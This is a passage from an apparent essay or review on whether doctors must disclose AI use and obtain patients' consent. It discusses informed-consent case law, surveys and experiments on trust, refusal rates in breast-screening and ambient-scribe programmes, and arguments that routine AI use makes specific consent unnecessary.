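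Cohen's conclusion depends on AI being like a journal article. If it is more like another doctor, the relevant cases are those about who treated the patient. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (New Jersey, 1983), a man said he had asked a particular urologist to remove his kidney stones. Two colleagues operated while that urologist was off duty. The court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate, and that the colleagues could be liable for battery, meaning physical contact without consent. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's supreme court required doctors to obtain consent before letting someone who is not a doctor perform significant parts of an operation, if this increases the patient's risk. A battery claim can also avoid the problem of causation. In *Grabowski v. Quigley*, where another surgeon had begun an operation before the chosen one arrived, a Pennsylvania court noted that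 patients can recover nominal damages even for a harmless unauthorised procedure.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, builds on this second comparison. A doctor might tell a patient that her MRI scan shows no tumour without mentioning that an algorithm made the determination. Rodriguez argues that non-human judgement is a material fact under *Canterbury*, because courts already treat the identity and role of the decision-maker as relevant to autonomy when another surgeon steps in, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it is no longer just a background tool and participates meaningfully in a diagnosis or treatment decision, but not to explain how it works, let patients veto it or provide care without it.

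Surgical cases are an imperfect guide to radiology. Mr Perna had chosen his surgeon, whereas many women never learn the name of the radiologist who reads their mammogram. Cohen notes that informed consent cases seldom concern diagnosis, and that patients have a stronger expectation that their doctor alone will perform an operation than that their doctor alone will form a recommendation. Even so, he thinks a patient might have a claim if she went to a famous diagnostician and a junior colleague secretly made the diagnosis. He finds the comparison stronger the more automatically doctors adopt what the AI recommends. The outsourced readings that Rodriguez mentions are the closest match to mammography, because in both cases the patient does not meet whoever examines the images.

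Cohen and Rodriguez agree more than their conclusions suggest. Cohen allows that a claim is more plausible when AI has an outsized role in the decision, and Rodriguez would not require doctors to mention background tools. They differ over the many cases in between, such as a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram before the radiologist looks. Rodriguez emphasises that such marks can steer the radiologist's attention and anchor her first impression. If they do, it is misleading to compare the program to a half-remembered lecture. Researchers can measure how much the program influences her, and its influence may grow as radiologists come to trust it.

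Other cases tie disclosure to unfamiliarity. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a Connecticut court held that a reasonable patient would want to know that the dentist was using equipment the dentist did not know well, in an office that was not ready to open. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a Utah hospital used a ventilator it had received only for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed while staff were moving a child, who died shortly afterwards. The court held that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. Cohen reports that later courts have made little use of the case. A duty based on unfamiliarity would end as staff gained experience, perhaps quickly.

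Routine use of AI would not remove the reason to disclose a conflict of interest. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a man's spleen without saying that he hoped to develop a cell line from it. California's supreme court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their judgement. Cohen sees some similarity when a hospital adopts AI to save money rather than to improve care. Even if every hospital did so, patients would still have reason to wonder whether a recommendation served their interests or the hospital's.

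Cohen thinks a patient might have a good claim for lack of informed consent if she asked whether AI had contributed and the doctor falsely said no. Some courts have allowed such claims against doctors who lied about their credentials when patients asked, though at least one court refused and suggested suing for fraud instead.

### How many decisions have to change?

Arguments from older cases don't establish whether patients care about AI. Jessica Findley and co-authors (2020) propose counting how many patients change their minds about whether to consent when they learn a given fact. As Hatherley reports their test, the fact is probably material if many do. Findley and her co-authors expect the use of AI to meet this test because the media have hyped AI and spread fear about it, and because people tend to avoid relying on algorithms even when algorithms perform better.

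Hatherley raises four objections, the first to Cohen's comparison of AI with a doctor's other sources. That comparison works for decision support but, as Cohen himself says, weakens as doctors follow the AI more automatically.

His next objection is that patients' preferences cannot settle what doctors ought to say. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions if they learned that their doctor was gay. A test that counted only changed decisions would then oblige gay doctors to disclose their sexuality, which is unacceptable. Courts need to exclude prejudice, and the word "reasonable" lets them do so. But the example does not show that a preference about AI is also a prejudice. A doctor's sexuality has no bearing on how well she reads a scan, whereas using software affects how the scan is read and which mistakes are likely.

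Hatherley also points out that the evidence of aversion concerned people who used algorithms themselves, so it did not show that patients avoid doctors who use them. This was a fair criticism of the evidence he discusses, and experiments on patients' decisions can address it.

Finally, Hatherley argues that a reasonable patient would not change her mind, because it is irrational to avoid an algorithm that performs better than people. This is convincing if her only reason is a general dislike of machines and the software is better for patients like her. It is less convincing if nobody has tested the software on such patients, or if she wants a second opinion that does not come from the same program. The judges in *Canterbury* accepted that a patient may decide for any reason that appeals to her, but did not require doctors to anticipate every such reason. Hatherley's last objection therefore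 depends on which refusals a judge would call reasonable rather than on how many patients refuse.

Suppose a clinic tells 100 women that software will help to read their mammograms, and 8 decline. Five years later it tells another 100 women, and 2 decline. Does this drop show that the software's involvement has become immaterial?

The test that Findley and co-authors propose does not provide an answer. Under that test, a large number of changed decisions is a sign that information is material, but a small number does not imply that it is immaterial. The test also does not specify whether 8 in 100 is large. Judges have taken a 1% risk of paralysis seriously, but that figure cannot serve as a threshold here because it measures how often a harm occurs. Almost every patient might attach significance to such a risk, so the figure does not show how many patients must care before a fact becomes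 material. The UK Supreme Court has also warned that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages".

How much the use of AI matters to a reasonable patient depends largely on why the number fell. If trials showed that the software finds more cancers, and this satisfied six women in every hundred who would once have refused it, then its use would matter less than it used to.

The women may instead have lost their alternative. Suppose that in the first year, a woman who declined waited an extra week for a second radiologist. By the fifth year, the clinic no longer employs one, so a woman who declines gets no mammogram. Six of the eight women who would have waited a week are unwilling to go unscreened, so they no longer decline, even though they object as much as ever. Others may still object but not bother to decline because they wrongly assume that the clinic would ignore a refusal.

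The count of refusals may also miss people who stay away. Suppose that 8 in every 100 women invited for screening object to the software throughout the five years. At first they don't learn about it until they arrive, so all 100 attend and 8 decline. Later, 6 of the 8 have heard about it and stay at home, so 94 attend and 2 decline. The clinic would record a fall in refusals from 8% to about 2% although no one had changed her mind, and more women would be missing screening without speaking to a radiologist.

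Judges would treat these possibilities differently. Under the professional standard, the count would be irrelevant, since only what doctors usually disclose matters. Under the reasonable-patient standard, the reason for the count would matter more than the count itself, and a clinic could not treat resignation as indifference. *Montgomery*'s second limb might protect the two women who still decline, if their doctor knew or should have known that the software's risks mattered to them. A woman who sued after the clinic stopped employing the second radiologist would probably fail on causation, because her only alternative would have been no mammogram, and a prudent person would rather have one read with software.

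To find out what had happened, the clinic could ask a random sample of the women it invited, including those who did not attend, what they already knew about the software. It could then offer them a real choice between a reading with software and one by radiologists alone, with the same wait for each. If about 8 in 100 chose radiologists alone, the earlier fall in refusals would be weak evidence that women had stopped caring. If only 2 in 100 did, and most of the others already knew about the software and were content with it, the clinic would have good grounds to stop telling every patient that software is involved. It would still have to tell patients about any material risk they did not know about.

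## Whether being told about AI changes what people decide

People who hear that a professional used AI tend to trust that professional less, and many say they would refuse AI in their own medical care. But when clinics offer patients the choice, very few refuse. These findings come from different kinds of study, and only the clinics' records show what patients actually decided.

### Trust and satisfaction

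*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, disclosing AI use reduced trust in the people who disclosed it. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell further when someone else exposed their AI use.

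In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Chen and Cui report a similar finding for medicine. They gave 1,762 American adults descriptions of a physician that differed only in what they mentioned about AI. Trust and willingness to seek care were highest when the physician was explicitly described as not using AI and lowest when the physician was described as using it extensively.

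*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of being told who wrote a reply from the effect of its text. In late 2023, 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system read replies to invented messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some replies, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 had written the others, which doctors had barely changed. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as the work of AI, labelled it as the work of a human, or left it unlabelled, so some labels were false.

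Participants rated their satisfaction with the AI's replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale than with doctors' replies. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on who wrote the reply, so a correctly labelled AI reply would score about 0.21 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor (0.30 − 0.09). Disclosure therefore removed less than a third of the satisfaction gained from the AI's reply. However, the messages were hypothetical, and the people who responded were older and better educated than those who didn't.

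Replies labeled as human-written scored about the same as replies with no label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may assume a person wrote a message unless told otherwise, though they did not test this directly. The argument from honesty depends on the same assumption.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Rae in which an AI label did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text but made them think its author was less qualified and less hard-working. Patients who mark down a reply they otherwise like may likewise be satisfied with the advice but think less of the doctor who sent it.

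### What people say they would choose

Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York who had already had appointments with an ambient scribe. Of these, 84 (81.6%) said they would consent after a brief description of the technology, and 57 (55.3%) after a longer one that covered its AI features, data storage and the companies involved. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, gives these figures as consent rates, but the patients were responding to sample wording in an online survey, not deciding whether to allow a scribe at a real appointment.

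The longer description also added several facts at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to AI alone. Patients' other answers suggest that they cared a great deal about who would have their data. Of the 103 patients, 61 did not want the scribe's vendor to have it, and almost all said that where the audio went and who could hear it were important to their decision. An ordinary tape recorder that sent its recordings to the same company might have put off many of the same people.

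People may want details about AI use even if those details make them less trusting. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on AI in news writing, about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and the researchers describe a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust. But at Duke, the most popular of five notices was the shortest, which said only that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools".

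*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a discrete choice experiment with 802 Australians eligible for breast screening. In this kind of experiment, participants choose repeatedly between invented options that differ in several ways, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters to them. About 42% of participants were strongly against AI, 40% cared mostly about its accuracy, and 18% had other concerns.

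On average, participants would accept AI in place of one of the two radiologists if their results came 10 days sooner. They would accept triage, in which specialists look only at the mammograms that AI has not classed as very low risk, if results came 21 days sooner. Results currently take about two weeks, so no clinic could offer that. Participants objected even more to an international company profiting from the software instead of the health department owning it. Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI in ways that people dislike could reduce screening participation by up to 22%.

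### What patients choose in clinics

Between February and October 2023, 17,421 women attended routine breast screening at NHS Grampian in Scotland while it was evaluating AI software, and 93 (0.5%) opted out, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that 43 women opted out of a London study at 12 screening sites, where software read 9,266 cases.

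Few patients refuse ambient scribes either. Doctors at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California used a scribe more than 2.5 million times in a year, and Lawrence and colleagues cite a refusal rate there of under 0.5%. Patients could read a one-page handout, and doctors obtained consent at the visit, according to the AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, found that of the 141 who used scribes, 63% routinely asked for consent, and they reported that at most 10% of patients declined. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a palliative care pilot in which all 21 patients agreed.

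Only 0.5% of women in Grampian opted out, yet 42% of Australians are strongly against AI in screening. One reason is that the women in Grampian lost no human review by taking part. Two people still read every mammogram, and the software could only prompt a further human review. The Australians were also considering programmes in which AI replaced radiologists. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* also describes an older experiment by Longoni and colleagues, which suggests that replacement can matter even when people are told accuracy is the same. Of the people offered a free stress diagnosis, 40% enrolled if a human clinician would make it but only 26% if a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate.

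Low refusal rates for AI scribes and extra AI checks of mammograms don't show that patients would accept a consultation led by AI. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports that 64% of 162 people attending a hospital for imaging thought health services should use AI, but that opposition to letting it make decisions by itself was strong.

Refusing also takes some effort. An opt-out system counts a woman as willing even if she never read the leaflet, and a patient asked in person may find it awkward to decline. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one physician asked Lawrence and colleagues.

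Some patients never get the chance to refuse an AI scribe. Clinicians at NYU Langone described using a "gut feeling" to identify patients who would not like the scribe. Physicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* also sometimes avoided introducing it, depending on how they expected patients to react. Clinic records therefore understate how many patients object, since doctors may not ask those most likely to do so. Surveys probably overstate how many would refuse.

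### Calling AI a tool

Patients in interviews often call AI the doctor's tool, and the man in the Belgian study who compared his doctor to a plumber saw that as a reason not to mention it. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 23 of the 51 patients surveyed were willing to have AI used in their own care, 23 were uncertain and 5 were unwilling. In follow-up interviews, patients accepted AI as a support for the physician but insisted that a physician remain responsible.

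These patients use "tool" to describe the limits they want to put on AI. A patient in the NYU Langone survey similarly thought a doctor should make the final diagnosis and AI should "merely be a tool that complements the existing visit". That patient would have good reason to want to know if the software took on a larger role. Of the 103 patients surveyed, 65 were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, but only 44 were comfortable with it supporting treatment decisions and 31 with it supporting diagnosis. Some wanted to hear about the scribe well before an appointment, by email or on a website.

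Professionals disagree about whether calling AI a tool means patients don't need to be told about it. Of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, 10 said patients should be informed and able to consent. Five saw no need for disclosure as long as a radiologist reviewed the results, and compared AI to the image processing that patients never hear about.

People who use AI may see less need to disclose it than the people who receive the result. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 American adults to imagine reading or writing a text, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story, for which the writer had used AI, and to say whether disclosure was necessary. The odds that a writer said yes were 79.7% lower than the odds for a reader. For example, if 80 in 100 readers thought disclosure necessary,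 about 45 in 100 writers would.

That estimate applies when the writer let the AI take the lead. When the writer closely steered the AI towards a specific goal, the gap almost disappears in the researchers' model, because readers see less need for disclosure and writers see slightly more. The writer's effort made no significant difference to either group's view.

If the same is true in clinics, doctors who send AI drafts with little thought may be the least inclined to mention it, though their patients would most want to know. Fang and colleagues suggest that writers may come to see AI as part of their infrastructure. That would be a problem under the professional standard, because the people who use AI also set the custom for disclosing it.

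### Familiarity

None of these studies followed the same people as they got used to AI, so they cannot show whether a patient who dislikes AI today will mind it less in five years. Researchers have instead compared people who are more and less familiar with AI. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even among people who used AI frequently. A favourable attitude to technology made the loss of trust smaller but did not eliminate it.

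The evidence from breast screening is mixed. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* reports that women who know more about AI tend to be more supportive of it. But in one study, women over 50 were less familiar with AI than younger women and supported it more. The older women were more likely to have been screened, so experience of screening may have mattered more than familiarity with AI.

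Comparisons like these cannot show that familiarity changes people's minds, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

There is some reason to expect the loss of trust to shrink. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a later paper by Schilke and Reimann, traces the loss to a sequence of judgements. When people hear that someone used AI, they first see that person's way of working as less typical, then the person as less committed to the job, and then the work as less authentic. If AI use became typical, the first step would weaken, and perhaps the later ones too. But a patient could find AI-drafted messages normal and still feel that her doctor had not bothered to write to her. Cavalier and colleagues think patients may get used to AI replies, whereas Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade.

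People may also stop disclosing AI use before others stop wanting to know about it. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) cite a survey of 777 researchers that identified the normalization of AI as a possible reason for not disclosing its use.

Cavalier and colleagues could measure the effect of familiarity by repeating their experiment every year with the same patients, randomly assigning the labels each time. They would need to reuse some of the original replies, since patients might otherwise become happier with AI messages only because the AI had improved. If the AI label still lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points after several years of routine use, familiarity would be a poor reason to expect patients to stop caring about AI involvement.

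### Lost trust as information and as harm

When disclosure reduces trust, it may be because patients have learned something that matters to them, which supports a duty to tell them. But if the same patients then refuse care that would have been better for them, disclosure has also done harm, which is a reason for caution.

The NYU Langone survey mostly supports the first. Patients had understandable concerns about who would hold their recordings, and those who decline a scribe still get treated. By the test Findley and her co-authors proposed, a drop from 84 to 57 would suggest that the added details were material, but it would not establish that the use of AI alone was.

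The Duke results are harder to interpret. The AI label lowered satisfaction whether or not AI had written the reply, so patients were not reacting to a fault in the text. This suggests prejudice, but it could also happen if patients value their doctor's personal attention, since a false label would disappoint them as much as a true one. Longoni's participants avoided the computer even though it was supposedly just as accurate. They may have been irrational, or wanted something from a clinician besides accuracy.

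The harm from refusing AI depends on what the patient gives up. In Grampian, routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and the further reviews that the software prompted found 11 more, or about 1 per 1,000 women. If the 93 women who opted out had the same risk, respecting their choice meant missing an expected 0.1 cancers or so, which is a small harm to accept.

The harm would be much greater if women avoided screening altogether. The service found 117 cancers with the software's help. If 10% of the women had stayed at home, it would have found about 105, fewer than it found without AI. A fall in attendance of about 9% would cancel out the gain from AI, and that is well below Pearce and colleagues' upper estimate of 22%. This calculation is rough because it combines Scottish results with an Australian survey and assumes that the women who stay away have an average risk of cancer.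 It also counts cancers found rather than lives saved.

A hospital could not safely avoid this harm by saying nothing, because patients might find out anyway. Suppose exposure by someone else would reduce trust in a hospital twice as much as disclosure would. Silence would then preserve more trust only if fewer than half of its patients found out. Silence may also become less effective as people learn how common AI is. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe a study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about whether AI had written the text. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy.

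Hospitals can better limit the harm by letting women decline the software without losing their mammogram, as NHS Grampian did, and by explaining how well it works. That information would matter to the 40% of Australians who cared mostly about accuracy. Telling a woman only that AI will check her mammogram leaves out that it helped find 11 cancers that routine reading had missed.

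## The argument that ordinary use removes the need for specific consent

Hospitals don't ask patients to agree to every ordinary tool that staff use, and AI may become an ordinary tool. The argument that specific consent to AI will then be unnecessary has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI becomes the standard of care for some task, such as reading mammograms.
2. A patient who gives general consent to her care agrees to the standard methods of providing it.
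3. Therefore she has already agreed to AI for that task, and the hospital doesn't need her specific consent.

The conclusion follows only if "standard" means the same thing in both premises. A method can be standard because most hospitals use it, because researchers have shown that it works, or because patients expect it. For X-rays all three are true, so nobody has to say which of them makes a separate consent form unnecessary. For AI, one can be true without the others. Some hospitals have adopted systems that had not been independently tested, and many patients don't know whether their doctors use AI at all.

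### Pruski's thought experiment

Pruski develops the argument by disputing two statements in 2021 guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO). In one, the WHO recommended that informed consent cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans, and said that patients who withhold consent should not lose essential services. In the other, it said there was "no precedent for seeking the consent of patients" to technologies for diagnosis or treatment, but warned that failing to disclose AI could undermine informed consent and public trust.

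Pruski thinks the claim about precedent is too sweeping. British doctors must disclose material risks under *Montgomery*, and the GDPR entitles people to information when a machine makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement, so some uses of AI already require disclosure. But he doubts that health services can always keep the WHO's promise of care for people who refuse AI.

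In a thought experiment, Pruski imagines a health professional who has no training in diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, and who uses an AI system that makes the diagnosis. He also supposes that NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS, finds that emergency departments get better results at lower cost with the system than without it. Pruski argues that it would then be odd to insist on disclosing the AI, because human care alone carries the greater risk, and that if doctors have to warn patients about anything, it should be that risk.

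Pruski compares a patient who refuses the AI but still wants a diagnosis to someone who turns down the best available treatment and asks for bloodletting. The patient is free to refuse, but courts will not force doctors to provide care that conflicts with their professional judgement. In principle the doctor should look for a colleague willing to work without the system, but there may not be one. Keeping a human-only service might also cost too much.

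If AI use became universal and patients had no alternative, a further problem would arise under the GDPR, which requires consent to data processing to be freely given. A patient who will get no care if she refuses cannot consent freely. A hospital that relied on consent as its legal basis for using her data could therefore lose that basis.

Pruski concludes that if AI-enhanced care becomes common, asking for specific consent to it will look "bizarre by current clinical standards", much as asking for consent to use the machines that analyse blood would. He wants regulators and health services to protect patients by evaluating and monitoring the technology. Because his argument is about the future, he still advises clinicians to volunteer that AI is involved while its use is uncommon.

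The thought experiment is persuasive about risk, but patients also make assumptions about who is treating them. A patient with a suspected clot, for example, might reasonably assume that the person holding the ultrasound probe knows how to diagnose one. Pruski points out that British patients may assume that a qualified practitioner will treat them. If a surgeon let a trained vet operate, the vet could be liable for battery even if the operation went perfectly. A patient's general consent therefore does not cover every method that produces good results. Pruski suggests that medical AI may acquire a status that allows clinicians to use it without explicit consent, but that status would have to come from something other than its accuracy.

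### A trial in which AI found more cancers

Breast screening in Sweden offers a real case to compare with Pruski's imaginary one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other group, AI software was used to choose whether one or two radiologists should read them, and to help the radiologists spot signs of cancer.

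Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Among women screened with AI, 1.55 per 1,000 had an interval cancer, which is one that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate without AI was 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main goal of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

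For a programme like Sweden's, this is strong evidence that AI-supported reading works, and it supports Pruski's point about which method is riskier. Radiologists missed about 26 of every 100 cancers without AI and about 20 with it. A clinic that still read mammograms without AI would have more reason to explain its choice than one that used it.

The same figures weaken the comparison with bloodletting. If 100 women with breast cancer refuse AI and two radiologists read their mammograms without it, the radiologists will find about 74 of the cancers, compared with about 80 with the software. If the clinic offers only AI-supported reading and the women stay away, screening will find none. Unaided reading is somewhat worse than reading with AI but far better than no screening, so the WHO's rule would protect these women as long as there are enough radiologists to follow it. Pruski's case for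 dropping the alternative is stronger in his own example, where nobody in the room could make the diagnosis without the system.

The Swedish researchers told women about the study in their screening invitations and let them opt out, rather than relying on general consent. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 (about 0.16%) opted out, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. Many women in the Swedish AI group had only one human reader, whereas the women in Grampian, who also rarely refused, kept both.

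However, a woman who stayed in the trial had only an even chance of getting AI, and according to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, neither she nor the nurse would know which group she was in. She might have felt differently about a clinic that used AI for everyone. The count also leaves out any women who read the invitation and did not come for screening.

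Norway goes further in a similar trial, asking women for written consent, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Consent to study participation AIMS Norway*. Research has its own consent rules, so neither country's trial determines what ordinary clinics should do. But the Swedish trial shows that a screening programme can tell a very large number of women about AI without many of them opting out.

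### Common systems that nobody has checked

Seamus Donahue, who manages a programme at the Indiana University Center for Bioethics, disputes the claim that patients implicitly consent to AI once it is the accepted medical standard. In *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, he compares people who say that AI is "here to stay" to a burglar who tells a homeowner to get used to his company. He cites a study in which about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and says that fewer than half of those hospitals checked them for bias. He argues that if the standard does not serve patients' interests, it cannot show that they have agreed to it.

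Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published the study in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Predictive models estimate, for example, which patients are likely to fall or get a serious infection, according to Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025). MedTech Dive reported that hospitals also use them for billing and scheduling. Of the hospitals with such models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Seventy-nine percent had at least some models from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

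Nong's 44% figure probably leaves out hospitals that checked only some of their models for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the same 2023 survey for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They also report 44%, but for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models. Another 29% had checked some or a few, so Donahue's wording makes the neglect sound more complete than it was.

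A year later, the share of hospitals using predictive models had risen from 66% to 71%, and the share checking all or most of them for bias had risen from 44% to 57%. But the share that had checked any at all rose only from 73% to 74%. In 2024, another 21% said they didn't know whether their hospital had checked for bias. A hospital that doesn't know this can't justifiably tell patients that its methods meet an accepted standard.

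An unchecked model may be unbiased, but hospitals have used poor models for a long time without noticing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses had not recognised how badly it performed during years of routine use, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

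The review also describes a widely used type of algorithm that selected patients for extra care. One such algorithm used past spending on a patient to measure how ill she was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. If more hospitals had adopted the algorithm, it would have become more standard in one sense, but the unfairness would also have spread.

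These cases defeat the argument from ordinary use if "standard" only means widely used, but not Pruski's version, because he assumes that regulators evaluate AI before clinicians stop mentioning it. His thought experiment starts with a favourable verdict from NICE.

Donahue's remedy is also weaker than his criticism. He wants hospitals to tell patients about AI and let them opt out, partly because he doubts that hospital leaders will protect them. He says rich hospitals adopt AI to keep costs down and poor ones can't afford to look for bias. He may be right on both points, but an opt-out would help only the patients who used it. The hospital would still be using a biased model on everyone else, as Spector-Bagdady and London argued about faulty tools in general.

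The argument also depends on which uses of AI have become standard. In 2024, 96% of hospitals with at least 400 beds used predictive models, but only 37% of hospitals outside a larger health system did. Among the hospitals that used them, nearly all predicted the course of inpatients' illnesses, while fewer than half used them to recommend treatments. The fastest growth was in billing and scheduling. A hospital could truthfully say that AI had become ordinary there even if its software for recommending treatment was new and rare. The first premise therefore has to refer to a particular tool and task, because patients' general consent to a hospital's billing software is not evidence that they consent to its treatment software.

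### What doctors use and what patients know

Patients may not expect an AI system to be used in their care even when it is common and well tested. The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Yet in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, only 16% of Americans said that a doctor or other healthcare provider had used AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

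The two figures measure different things. In the association's full report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said they used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes. The press release also counts as users the 9% who were unsure which of these their practice offered, although they did not say they used AI. The increase since 2023 is also hard to interpret, because the association has lengthened the list and added an option for being unsure.

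Patients would not see many of the listed uses, or would not think of them as part of their own care. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39% of physicians). Physicians also used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes (28%), draft replies to patients' messages (19%) and assist with diagnosis (17%). A patient whose doctor had read an AI summary of a new guideline might reasonably say that nobody had used AI in her healthcare.

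Pew asked people whether, to the best of their knowledge, a provider had ever used AI in their care. Sixteen percent said yes, 37% said no, and 46% weren't sure. The second premise depends on what patients expect, and the answers are much better evidence of that than of how much AI their doctors used. They measure actual use poorly because the question was about what people knew.

Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, compares these surveys with the hospital figures. He notes that subtracting 16 from 81 does not measure patients' ignorance, but he still takes the gap as a sign that few patients know when doctors and hospitals use AI. That seems right, and the best evidence is that nearly half of adults could not say whether AI had played any part in their care. Of the 16% who thought it had, only 22% said they understood its role extremely or very well, which is about 3.5% of all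 adults (0.16 × 0.22).

A patient who is unsure, however, at least realises that her doctor may be using AI, and she could ask. A doctor's silence is more likely to mislead the 37% who think nobody has used AI, though some of them are surely right.

Doctors and patients also seem to disagree about how important it is to disclose AI use. In the Pew survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them when AI is used. About 80% wanted to know when AI analyses scans, makes a diagnosis or explains laboratory results, and 56% wanted to know even when it schedules appointments.

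The AMA asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear rules on liability came first, new requirements for patient consent sixth, and new requirements for disclosure last. The question was about doctors' own trust, not what they owe patients, so a doctor could rank disclosure last and still favour it. But the low ranking fits the gap that Fang and colleagues found between people who use AI and people who receive the result.

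### Silence as a source of implied consent

A hospital might argue that its patients implicitly consent to AI because everybody knows that hospitals use it. This would be a fair defence if patients did know, but they have had little chance to learn if the hospital and others like it have never mentioned their software. The hospital would then be inferring consent from knowledge that its own silence had kept patients from gaining. And if it stayed silent because it assumed they had consented, patients might never gain the knowledge that could justify its silence.

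The loop resembles the one Cohen noticed in the law on materiality, but it is more damaging to a claim of implied consent, because that claim is about what patients have already agreed to. A patient who has never heard of a practice can't have agreed to it by expecting it, though its use could still matter to her.

Defenders of general consent can reply that patients don't need to know about every tool. Pruski mentions anaesthetists, who can choose among many systems to monitor how much blood a patient's heart pumps during surgery. Most patients have never heard of these systems, but nobody thinks this makes their consent invalid. They agree to the operation and leave the choice of equipment to the anaesthetist. On this view, patients could leave the use of AI to their doctors in the same way, and what they expect would hardly matter.

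This reply is convincing for tools that patients are happy to leave to a professional. It is less convincing for AI, because most people Pew surveyed said they wanted to be told about its use. A patient who wants to know if AI is used to read her scans has not simply left the choice of tools to the radiologist.

The Pew survey isn't conclusive, though. Respondents give up nothing by saying they want information, and Pew did not ask about older equipment such as heart monitors. If 70% also said they wanted to be told about heart monitors, the answers would show a general liking for information rather than a special concern about AI. A survey that asked the same question about both could distinguish these explanations.

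Pruski's own advice avoids the loop if clinicians first tell patients about AI and stop only once patients expect it. Many hospitals in the United States seem to have skipped the first step. In 2024, 71% of them used predictive models, but two years later only 16% of adults said that a provider had used AI in their care. Some of the others had probably never been in one of those hospitals or been assessed by a model. Still, American hospitals that stopped asking for consent now, on the ground that AI is ordinary, would be relying on an awareness that most of their patients don't have.

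### Public information in place of individual consent

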